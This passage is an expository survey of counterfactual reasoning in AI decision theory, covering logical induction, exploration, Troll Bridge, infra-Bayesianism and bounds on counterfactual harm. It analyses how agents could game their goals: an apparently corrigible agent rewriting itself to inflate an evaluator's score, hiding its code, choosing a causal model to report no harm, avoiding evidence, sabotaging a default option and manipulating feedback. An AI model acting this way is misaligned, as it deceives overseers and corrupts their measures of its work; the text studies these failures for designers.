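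A weaker opponent can exploit the agent's skill at prediction. In a game Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither wins anything. The human knows the agent can predict people, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9.

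The order of the agent's own search can be enough, though, even without an opponent. In the example of the program that always outputs Low, the evaluator recommended Med only because it checked Med before High. A programmer or automatic tuning process that sets the search order may therefore also be setting the agent's choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar danger from a predictor that shares its predictions. If an agent would act as predicted whichever of two predictions it heard, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. Heitzig had the same worry about oracles that pick among several self-fulfilling answers, a choice that the search order makes in a proof-based agent.

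The most serious case for a designer is an agent whose goal contains a logical counterfactual. Hudson's corrigible agent, for example, is rewarded with the value its action would have had if it had refused an update. An evaluator could calculate this by looking for a proof of "if the program refuses, its work is worth v", starting with v = 10 and working down to 0. As long as the evaluator can't prove in arithmetic whether the program will refuse, it might find only the correct value, say 6. But the agent can replace its decision procedure with a single line that always accepts. The evaluator can then easily prove that the program never refuses, and therefore that "if the program refuses, its work is worth 10". The agent's score rises from 6 to 10 with no change in its work.

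Playing chicken doesn't prevent this, because it only stops an agent from finding proofs it doesn't want. Here the agent benefits from the proof, and the evaluator has no control over what the agent outputs. The designer could have the evaluator start with the lowest value instead, but a predictable program would then score 0. That would give the agent a reason to make its own code hard to analyze, which its operators would not want.

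The designer could also hide the agent's code from the evaluator, so that the evaluator can't prove what the agent will do. But the evaluator needs the code to recognize the agent's copies, and recognizing copies was the reason for using proofs. The evaluator would need to know enough about the program to find it anywhere in the world, but too little to work out what it does.

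## Counterfactuals learned by prediction and exploration

An evaluator can assign probabilities to a program's possible outputs before working out what the program will do. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the standard theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even though someone who hasn't calculated the digit should put the chance of a 7 at about 10%.

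Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices count as rational if no efficiently computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A trader who notices a pattern in a program's outputs will therefore move the price long before anyone has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer can run such a market, and that its prices become logically consistent in the limit.

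*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) still presents logical induction as a precise way for an agent to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes resources and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. The algorithm also makes no decisions, so a designer has to add a rule for turning prices into actions.

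### Bets on actions the agent never takes

The simplest rule is to look up the expected utility conditional on each action and take the action with the highest value. Garrabrant found a flaw in this rule in 2017. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill.

Conditional prices come from conditional bets, which are void if the condition fails. To bet at 40 cents that B is true if A is, a trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells 0.4 shares in "A". At market prices, the sale pays for the purchase. If both statements are true, the trader gains 60 cents, and if only A is true, the trader loses 40 cents. If A is false, all the shares are worthless, so nobody gains or loses.

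Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the 5 and nothing if it takes the 10. Nobody else can afford to move these prices, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round. This is the five-and-ten problem again, with a rich trader in place of the spurious proof.

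The flaw is worse when the counterfactual is part of the goal. Hudson's corrigible agent earns whatever its action would have been worth if it had refused an update. If a market estimates that value and the agent always accepts, all bets conditional on refusal are void. The market could estimate the value at 10 when it is 6, and no trader would lose money.

One reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is a fair test. Another person replied that researchers often look at the worst case because these markets are hard to analyze precisely. Others pointed out that a market would handle the two bills correctly if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved, since the payoffs follow from a very short program. But a designer would want a market mainly for cases where nobody can prove an action's consequences.

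### Taking every action occasionally

Garrabrant considers fixing this with exploration, where the agent takes every action with some small probability, whatever the prices are. If it takes the 10 in 1 round out of 100, the rich trader loses money in those rounds and eventually runs out. The agent then learns to take the 10 in nearly every round. Like randomly erasing an oracle's answers, exploration makes the supposed event happen often enough for experience to correct the estimate.

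Exploration is dangerous because some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. An agent that explores a catastrophic action with probability one in a million at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in its first million decisions.

Exploration also creates two ways of taking the same action, which can have different consequences. Suppose the agent receives the value of its bill plus 100 times the probability the market assigned to it taking the 5. It explores each bill 1% of the time.

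- If it usually takes the 5, it gets 99 + 5 = 104. When it explores the 10, it gets 109.
- If it usually takes the 10, it gets 1 + 10 = 11. When it explores the 5, it gets 6.

In both cases the 10 looks better by 5, so the agent settles on the 10 and earns 11 instead of 104. The market sets its probability without knowing when the agent will explore, so the agent never learns from exploring what a predictable choice would have earned. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. Random defections get high payoffs because the opponent doesn't predict them, so the agent learns to defect, and then the opponent learns to predict defection. A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would avoid this problem.

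An environment can also punish exploration directly. Suppose crossing a bridge earns a reward of 10, but a hostile neighbor turns this into a loss of 10 whenever the agent crosses only to explore. An agent that learns only by trial and error may never find out that an ordinary crossing is safe. To cause this, the neighbor needs to act only on the rare exploratory crossings.

In Hudson's case, the agent itself might exploit the exploration. If it can foresee the rounds in which it will have to refuse an update, it can save scarce resources for those rounds. Its work then looks unusually valuable after a refusal, which raises its reward in all the other rounds.

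Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace random exploration with tests of specific promises. Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- Its own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

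In the choice between the two bills, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and predicts a reward of 10. An agent that expects only 5 has to test this hypothesis. The prediction comes true, so the agent can't go on rejecting the hypothesis, and a rich trader can't keep the agent from learning the value of the 10. But the agent must also test a hypothesis that predicts a huge reward for a catastrophic action.

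The theory leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined. For example, one option might give a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 if the agent chooses the first and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew both rewards would always prefer the option it wasn't going to take. Since the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent can learn to take the first and expect 1/2. This is a good way to choose, but it doesn't help a designer whose goal refers to the value of an action the agent didn't take.

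### Forgetting whether one is exploring

Another proposal tries to give those untaken actions a value. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. As *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines it, the oracle takes a program that always outputs 0 or 1 and reports whether the probability of a 1 is above or below some number p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

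The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed in that case.

In the proposal, the agent gets a message that encodes a hidden fact about the world and whether the agent is about to explore. It then states the utility it expects from each action and, unless it is exploring, takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent also has accurate probabilities for its own behavior, even though that behavior depends on those probabilities. The oracle resolves this circularity.

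Suppose the message means "the coin landed heads, and you are not exploring", and the agent always goes left in that case. The probability of going right is then zero, and conditioning on it gives 0/0. The agent avoids this in three steps:

1. It uses the message to work out that the coin landed heads.
2. It forgets the message but remembers the coin.
3. It conditions on going right.

The agent no longer knows that it isn't exploring, so it could still go right by exploration, and going right that way wouldn't change the probability that the coin landed heads. The first two steps resemble abduction in a structural causal model.

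The agent doesn't know in advance which part of the message describes the world. It tries every way of decoding the message that correctly identifies exploration and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. The proposal includes proofs that this agent gets as much utility as possible and that its estimate for the action it takes is usually accurate. If it explores once in 10,000 rounds, the error is below 4% of the maximum utility in at least 99% of the other rounds.

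That accuracy guarantee doesn't cover the actions the agent rejects, so a goal that refers to one of them could still use a badly wrong estimate. The proofs also assume that the outcome depends only on the action and the hidden fact, which is false if a neighbor punishes exploration.

Recent work has used reflective oracles mainly for agents that have to model themselves and one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses them to build a set of hypotheses that includes worlds containing agents that reason with the same set. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this type of agent an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, because a computer can approximate these oracles ever more closely. But an agent's consistent beliefs about its own behavior don't determine what would have happened if it had acted differently.

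### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that defeats agents which reason about their own actions by proof, and many that use probabilities too. Abram Demski wrote it up as a story about a troll who blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if arithmetic is inconsistent:

- If the agent crosses and arithmetic is consistent, it gets 10.
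- If it crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, it gets −10.
- If it stays where it is, it gets 0.

The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, so it crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10. One would expect it to be unsure about crossing, since arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Instead, it becomes certain of disaster:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
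2. It must then have found another proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. Arithmetic can verify that the agent finds this proof and crosses. It therefore proves two different payoffs for the same crossing, so it is inconsistent.
4. If arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. A proof that crossing pays −10 would therefore make it true that crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove it.
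6. The agent finds the proof and stays where it is.

Arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, so the agent could have crossed safely.

One reader defended the agent's reasoning by arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent reasoner can do that. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether it is insane. Otherwise the player might avoid a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. In Demski's view, the agent wrongly treats its own action as evidence of a hidden defect, which is the same mistake the man who avoided doctors made.

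The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected utility, except that it crosses if it becomes certain that it won't. This exception, a version of playing chicken, keeps the conditional expectations well defined. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing would look worse than staying, so the agent could cross only because of the exception, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

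The size of the loss hardly matters. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gained 10 from a safe crossing, it would still refuse to cross, because it thinks the explosion is certain if it crosses.

According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction and exploration can cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Nobody can say in general when this will happen. Levine lists the required length of the proofs that Löb's theorem guarantees as an open problem. Even a long test would therefore give no warning that the agent was about to stop.

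A troll could exploit this with very little effort. The agent doesn't cross the bridge because of a proof about what the troll would do, so the troll may never have to blow anything up. Demski doesn't think such situations are common, and suggests that a real case might involve alien superintelligences. The example is meant to test definitions of a counterfactual. It shows that playing chicken and exploration, which fixed the five-and-ten problem, create a new problem for any agent that respects proofs.

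### Demski's subjective counterfactuals

In 2021 Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", then softened the claim to say it was settled if the mathematics works out. Demski started from Eisenstat's idea that counterfactuals could work like probabilities, with a few rules and a lot of freedom. Probability theory only requires a person's probabilities to fit together, for instance that the chances of rain and no rain tomorrow add up to 1. It doesn't specify the correct probability of rain.

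The main rule in the most permissive version is that if an agent believes "if I did B, then A would happen" and it does B, then A must happen. This makes counterfactuals about the chosen action testable but leaves those about other actions almost unconstrained. In particular, a proof that crossing yields −10 doesn't force the agent to expect −10 from crossing. The agent might cross anyway, so step 2 of the Troll Bridge argument fails and the proof can't be completed.

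Demski thinks this version allows too much, because a bookmaker can profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 5 conditional on taking some action, but counterfactually expects 10 from it. Before the choice, the bookmaker pays the agent 6 for a contract that pays out the agent's utility and is void if the agent doesn't take the action. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to sell the contract back for 9 as part of the action. Both deals look good to the agent if it uses conditional expectations for the first and counterfactual ones for the second. If it takes the action, it loses 3 whatever happens.

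The permissive version can also prevent learning. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of $10 and $1, one group of traders might think the boxes' contents are fixed, so taking both always pays $1 more. Another group might think one box pays $10 and both pay $1. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second group predicted. But the permissive version also settles bets about the action not taken. If the first group has more money, the market settles those bets as if taking both would have paid $11, and the second group loses its bet. Demski suspects the first group can keep control forever, but has only sketched the argument.

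Garrabrant's rich trader could misprice an untaken action because bets about it were void. Here those bets remain valid, but only the market's own prices can settle them, so the richest traders still control the outcome.

Demski therefore looks for a version that meets these conditions:

- Where the agent gets good feedback, its counterfactual expectations must come to equal its conditional ones. The bookmaker then has nothing to exploit.
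- The two must not be equal by definition. When the agent reasons about a hypothetical case, they may come apart.
- A proof that an action leads to some payoff must not automatically fix the counterfactual expectation for that action.

At Troll Bridge, such an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing might both be 10. If it supposes that there is a proof that crossing leads to disaster, its conditional expectation falls to −10 but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so it would still cross. The proof therefore fails, and the two expectations never actually differ. If the troll instead punished every agent that doesn't decide by conditioning, staying put would be the right choice and there would be no paradox.

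Demski has not constructed an agent with these properties. One might be built by adding more rules to the permissive version, or by using a new type of conditional bet that is void when its condition fails, but whose price doesn't have to follow every proof. Using such bets would mean giving up the usual definition of conditional probability, which Demski acknowledges is radical, and would probably also require some form of playing chicken.

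The plan replaces forced exploration with experiments that the agent considers worth the risk. Such an agent needs some assurance that no experiment is catastrophic, which people could provide. People could also tell the agent what some of its untaken actions would have led to, which would settle the bets about those actions. Demski proposes asking for such feedback only when an expectation looks very wrong, and doesn't expect the plan to stop an agent from manipulating the people who give the feedback.

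### Preparing for the worst case

Garrabrant's second obstacle involves a secret bit that the agent knows. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. Once the agent sees a 0, taking the 5 no longer benefits it. An agent that chose a policy before seeing the bit would take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1, but Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this kind of policy choice with logical induction.

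Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, evaluates whole policies. Its agent works with a set of probability distributions without averaging over them. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the agent chooses as if an adversary will pick the worst distribution in the set. The agent can therefore have guarantees in a world too complicated for it to model, such as one containing a predictor that simulates it.

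Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) shows how this works in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The adversary chooses which policy the predictor foresaw:

| Agent's policy | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1 million | Contradiction |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction | $1,000 |

A contradiction counts as zero loss, so an adversary trying to hurt the agent gains nothing by choosing it. The worst case is therefore $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The agent takes one box, without having to work out what the other choice would have paid after the predictor had filled the box.

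The method also handles a problem related to the secret-bit problem. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays the $100 when the coin lands heads.

Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. Gelb's analysis supports a slightly weaker claim. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it foresees that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. An agent with that policy should get $1 million. But the adversary can suppose that the predictor foresaw the opposite and left the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never does anything that contradicts the prediction, and it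 learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy is.

Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, it requires every bad policy to differ from the best one in at least one situation that arises under the bad policy. If the condition holds, the agent's results approach the best possible ones over many rounds. A little noise can also be enough. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake in 1% of the rounds where it should leave it empty. Like exploration, each mistake gives the agent a chance to contradict the adversary's story, which would otherwise go untested. After 500 rounds, the story keeps less than 1% of its original weight.

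Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this type in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It was designed for small problems without a sequence of states. With $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

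Another experiment tested how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. Each agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

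This caution can also be exploited. A competitor can keep the agent away from a good option, without making it dangerous, by getting a world where that option is dangerous onto the agent's list of possibilities. The method also gives an untaken policy a guaranteed minimum instead of a best estimate. A goal might compare the agent's results with that minimum, as when a side-effect penalty uses a default policy as its baseline. A pessimistic list would then make almost anything the agent does look like an improvement.

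Demski worries that infra-Bayesianism doesn't "respect logic", meaning that it doesn't assign probability 1 to what the agent can prove and 0 to what it can refute. Kosoy asked for a case in which an agent would fail for this reason. Demski had none, and didn't claim that such an agent would be defective. Such an agent might cross Troll Bridge without difficulty because it discards hypotheses that perform badly. But Demski objects that this wouldn't explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like, or how a system that does reason logically internally would avoid the trap. Kosoy suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

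## Whether any evidence fixes the right counterfactual

Many of the exploits described so far rely on an estimate that better evidence could correct. Evidence can't settle some counterfactuals, because models that fit every possible observation still imply different answers about what would have happened.

Suppose a hospital has an old drug and a new one, and each cures half of the patients who take it. A patient takes the new drug and stays ill. Would the old drug have cured them? Here are three possible models:

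- With a shared coin, one toss per patient decides whether they recover, whichever drug they take. The old drug would have failed too.
- With an inverted coin, one toss decides which of the two drugs works for that patient. The old drug would have worked.
- With independent coins, each drug has its own toss. The old drug would have worked half the time.

The probability that a patient on the new drug stays ill but would have recovered on the old one is therefore 0, 1/2 or 1/4. A randomized trial can't distinguish the models, because under all three, half of each group recovers. Giving the patient the old drug afterwards doesn't help either, because the patient has already had the new one. The three models also share a causal graph, so knowing the correct graph doesn't show which model is right.

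Now suppose an agent chooses which drug to give. It scores 1 for a cure and 0.1 for using the new drug, which is cheaper. Its score is reduced by the probability that the patient stays ill but would have recovered on the old drug.

| Model | Harm from the new drug | Score for the new drug | Score for the old drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Independent coins | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
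| Inverted coin | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An agent that is allowed to choose its own model will pick the shared coin, switch every patient to the new drug and report that it harms nobody. An automatic search that kept the highest-scoring model among those that fit the records would do the same.

The data do limit this. If the new drug cured only 40% of patients, at least 10% would count as harmed under every model, and as many as 50% under some. The agent can explain away any harm beyond the 10% net loss.

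An agent that picks its own model can also gain by not collecting evidence. Suppose half of the patients carry a gene, and the old drug cures exactly the carriers while the new one cures exactly the others. A trial that recorded the gene would establish the inverted coin, because carriers would always recover on the old drug and never on the new one. So evidence can sometimes fix the counterfactual, but only by making the results predictable. Recording such a fact can raise but never lower the smallest amount of harm consistent with the data, so the agent has a reason not to test for the gene.

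### Environments that one agent can't tell apart

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) makes this problem precise. Two environments are equivalent if a single agent can't tell them apart by anything it does or observes. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents sharing an environment can't tell them apart either.

Agents share an environment in this sense only if the same chance outcomes apply to all of them. Armstrong represents these outcomes as a table, drawn at random at the start, that lists what every action would lead to in every state at every turn. Two agents that take the same action in the same state at the same turn therefore get the same result. Counterfactually equivalent environments give the same joint probabilities for what any group of such agents would see.

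Armstrong's example has two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. If chance determines each action's outcome separately, there are four possible pairs of outcomes, each with probability 1/4. If one hidden starting state determines both outcomes, only two pairs are possible, each with probability 1/2. A single agent can't tell these environments apart, but two agents that take different actions could, because some pairs occur a quarter of the time in the first environment and never in the second.

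Two neighboring farmers who plant different crops under the same rain can learn how the yields of the two crops are related. To treat this as evidence about what would have happened if one of them had planted the other crop, they have to assume that the neighbor's field can stand in for that farmer's own. A patient has no comparable stand-in to show how they would have responded to a different treatment.

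Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every environment has a counterfactually equivalent version in which the only random event is the choice of starting state. The general construction stores the whole table in the state, so the small example ends up with 488,281,250 states when 8 would be enough. The same learning processes count as learning about the starting state in all such versions. Designers who want a goal to depend only on facts about the environment can therefore use whichever version is convenient.

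These results don't identify the correct table of luck for a real environment. Armstrong starts from a description of the environment and assumes an independent draw for each combination of state and action. If a designer writes "either drug cures with probability 1/2", this assumption gives each drug its own independent coin. If the designer instead puts a coin into the patient's hidden starting state, the same assumption can give either of the other two answers. The theorem preserves the answer that the description implies, and observation can't show which description is right.

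The choice also matters for goals based on a default policy. The chess agent's default was not to swap its goal. Swapping and then losing on purpose is worth only 0.01 if the coin would have landed the same way without the swap, as was assumed earlier. It is worth 0.5, as much as honest play, if the two tosses are independent, and 0.99 if the coin would have landed the other way. Armstrong's rule uses separate tosses for "swapped" and "not swapped" if the description treats them as different states, so after a swap the agent would no longer care whether it won.

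### A penalty for harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes a good case for having goals of this kind at all. It describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

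Their definition compares the result with what a default action ā, such as no treatment, would have produced. For an action a in context x with outcome y, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over the outcomes y\* that the default might have had

Because of the maximum, only cases where the person would have been better off count as harm. The agent then maximizes U − λh, where λ sets its aversion to harm. With λ = 1 and a recovery worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, while treatment 2, which harms 10% of patients, scores 0.7.

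Penalizing risk has different effects from penalizing harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An agent that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An agent that penalizes variance never makes the trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment because it treats ordinary market losses as losses it caused. An agent with enough aversion to harm makes the trade. A shared coin is easy to defend here, since the market presumably moves the same way whatever the assistant does with Alice's money.

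Richens and colleagues also prove that no score based only on the context, action and outcome can replace the counterfactual. For any such score, the environment can change in a way that makes maximizing the score lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. The proof assumes only that, among the default action and two others, none is better than another regardless of its outcome.

The proof constructs environments that produce the same data but contain different amounts of harm. A score computed from the data ranks the actions identically in all of them, so it must be wrong in at least one. But a harm-averse agent can't use the data to determine which of these environments it is in, so experiments can't supply the counterfactuals that the proof shows designers need.

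Even the 10% harm figure for treatment 2 assumes that half of the 20% of patients it kills would have survived the disease. The harm is zero if the disease would have killed all of them anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived it. An autopsy could show that the treatment caused a death without showing whether the disease would have killed that patient.

Richens and colleagues applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to randomized trials. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A dose with 90% less harm than the most effective one had only 2% less benefit. The model assumes that a patient's random fluctuation in symptoms would have been the same without the drug. If each dose instead had an independent fluctuation, the model would estimate more harm but predict the same trial results.

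One alternative is to compare the outcome with a fixed standard. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) does this by adding a default utility to the causal model. But as Richens and colleagues describe the paper's definition of harm, it also requires that another action would have led to a better result, so it still needs a counterfactual.

### Assuming the worst model

The main reply to all this is to stop choosing one model. Designers can compute the range of answers across every model that fits the data, and have the agent assume the worst. For two actions with good or bad results, where action 0 is the default, Richens and colleagues give the upper bound:

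P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}

Experiments can measure both terms on the right. The bound for the new drug is 1/2, so the agent scores the drug at 0.1 and keeps using the old one. The agent can't improve this score by arguing for the shared coin.

The incentive to avoid measurements also disappears. Recording another fact about patients before treatment can lower the worst-case harm but never raise it. If a gene test showed that carriers recover on either drug and other patients on neither, the worst-case harm would fall from 1/2 to 0, so an agent that assumes the worst has a reason to run the test.

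But an agent this cautious rejects good options along with bad ones. In the example with the deadly disease, the worst-case harm of each treatment is 20% based on outcome data. With λ = 2, each scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent would withhold even treatment 1, which harms nobody. The default action never counts as harmful, so the less the agent knows about the alternatives, the more often it chooses the default.

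An agent could also exploit the bound, because worst-case harm can't exceed the rate at which the default succeeds. If the agent spoiled the hospital's stock of the old drug so that it cured only 10% of patients, the worst-case harm of the new drug would fall from 50% to 10%. The designers would have to measure the default's success rate before the agent could affect it.

### Bounds for sequences of decisions

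*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026; first posted in 2025) extends the method to many decisions in a row. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The question is what would have happened at each step of a recorded sequence if the agent had been in another state or acted differently.

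They use tables of luck like Armstrong's, but instead of assuming independent draws, they consider every distribution over tables that matches the known transition probabilities. The number of tables is enormous. With only 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10⁴⁰ for a single step. Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to search them. If the observed transition had probability q and the alternative transition has probability p, then without further assumptions its counterfactual probability lies between:

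- max{0, (p − (1 − q)) / q}
- min{1, p / q}

The range is narrow when events are predictable. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, it runs from about 0.78 to 0.89. With q = p = 0.5, as for the two drugs, it runs from 0 to 1, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Such ranges quickly become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, the outcome would have changed only to one that had become more likely relative to the observed one. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and observing that a possible outcome didn't occur can't make that outcome more likely.

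Both assumptions sound reasonable, but stability determines the answer for the two drugs. Staying ill was equally likely on either drug, so under stability a patient who stayed ill on the new one would have stayed ill on the old one. This is the shared coin, under which the new drug is harmless. The result also depends on how the designer labels the states. If every label also names the drug, as in "ill after the old drug" and "recovered after the new drug", the two drugs have no result in common. Neither assumption then applies, and the range is again 0 to 1. Whoever chooses the labels can therefore remove the whole penalty by leaving out the drug's name. Lally and colleagues let users drop the assumptions where an expert thinks they don't hold, but the expert can't judge this from the transition data.

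Their agent picks the policy with the best worst-case reward inside these ranges. They compared it with an agent that assumes the popular Gumbel-max model. This model gives every possible outcome a random number, adds that number to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and selects the outcome with the highest total. To compute a counterfactual, it uses random numbers consistent with what happened. The table gives average worst-case rewards over 100 recorded paths.

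| Task | Average width of the ranges | Worst-case policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with little noise | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid with much noise | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The first policy was certain to score highest, since it maximizes exactly what the table measures. The size of the gaps is more informative, because it shows how much worse a policy can do by relying on one model when another fits the data equally well.

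The worst-case policy's caution was a disadvantage on other measures. In the noisy grid, it often repeated the recorded actions because it couldn't guarantee an improvement, while the Gumbel-max policy sometimes earned more and sometimes far less. For one sepsis patient whose recorded treatment ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on the recorded treatment.

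### More data narrows the range only so far

The 2026 work assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A follow-up from October 2026, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, estimates them from recorded paths. It puts a confidence interval around each probability and finds bounds that hold for every causal model under every set of probabilities in those intervals.

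In the low-noise grid, the evaluated policy has a true average return of 333. The table shows the average bounds on the return it would have had on individual recorded paths.

| Paths used for learning | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data removed much of the statistical uncertainty, but a gap of 138 remained even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Evidence can determine the policy's average return without determining what it would have earned on a particular occasion. Designers can avoid this problem if their goal needs only the average, but not if they want to penalize harm to individuals.

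Lally and colleagues also look for the fewest changes to actions that would have guaranteed a given average reward under every model. On one path that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent would never have reached the goal. If two actions were changed, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time, even under a model chosen to be unfavorable. Fewer changes often seemed to be enough under the Gumbel-max model.

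Bounding each probability separately can make the guarantees stricter than necessary, because the worst case may combine values from different causal models and match none of them. An agent may then reject a plan because of a scenario that its own assumptions rule out.

### Choosing a model for a purpose

Perhaps a model of a counterfactual can be correct only relative to what its user needs it for. A hospital deciding which drug to buy next year needs only the cure rates, which are the same for all three coins. A court deciding whether to compensate one patient needs more than the cure rates, and might adopt a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

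*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the purpose of a counterfactual can guide the choice of causal model. In one example, an agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Earlier methods apply the Gumbel-max model to tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. Because the agent picked "2" in the bear scene, these methods make "2" more likely in the lion scene. The agent therefore becomes more likely to face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious.

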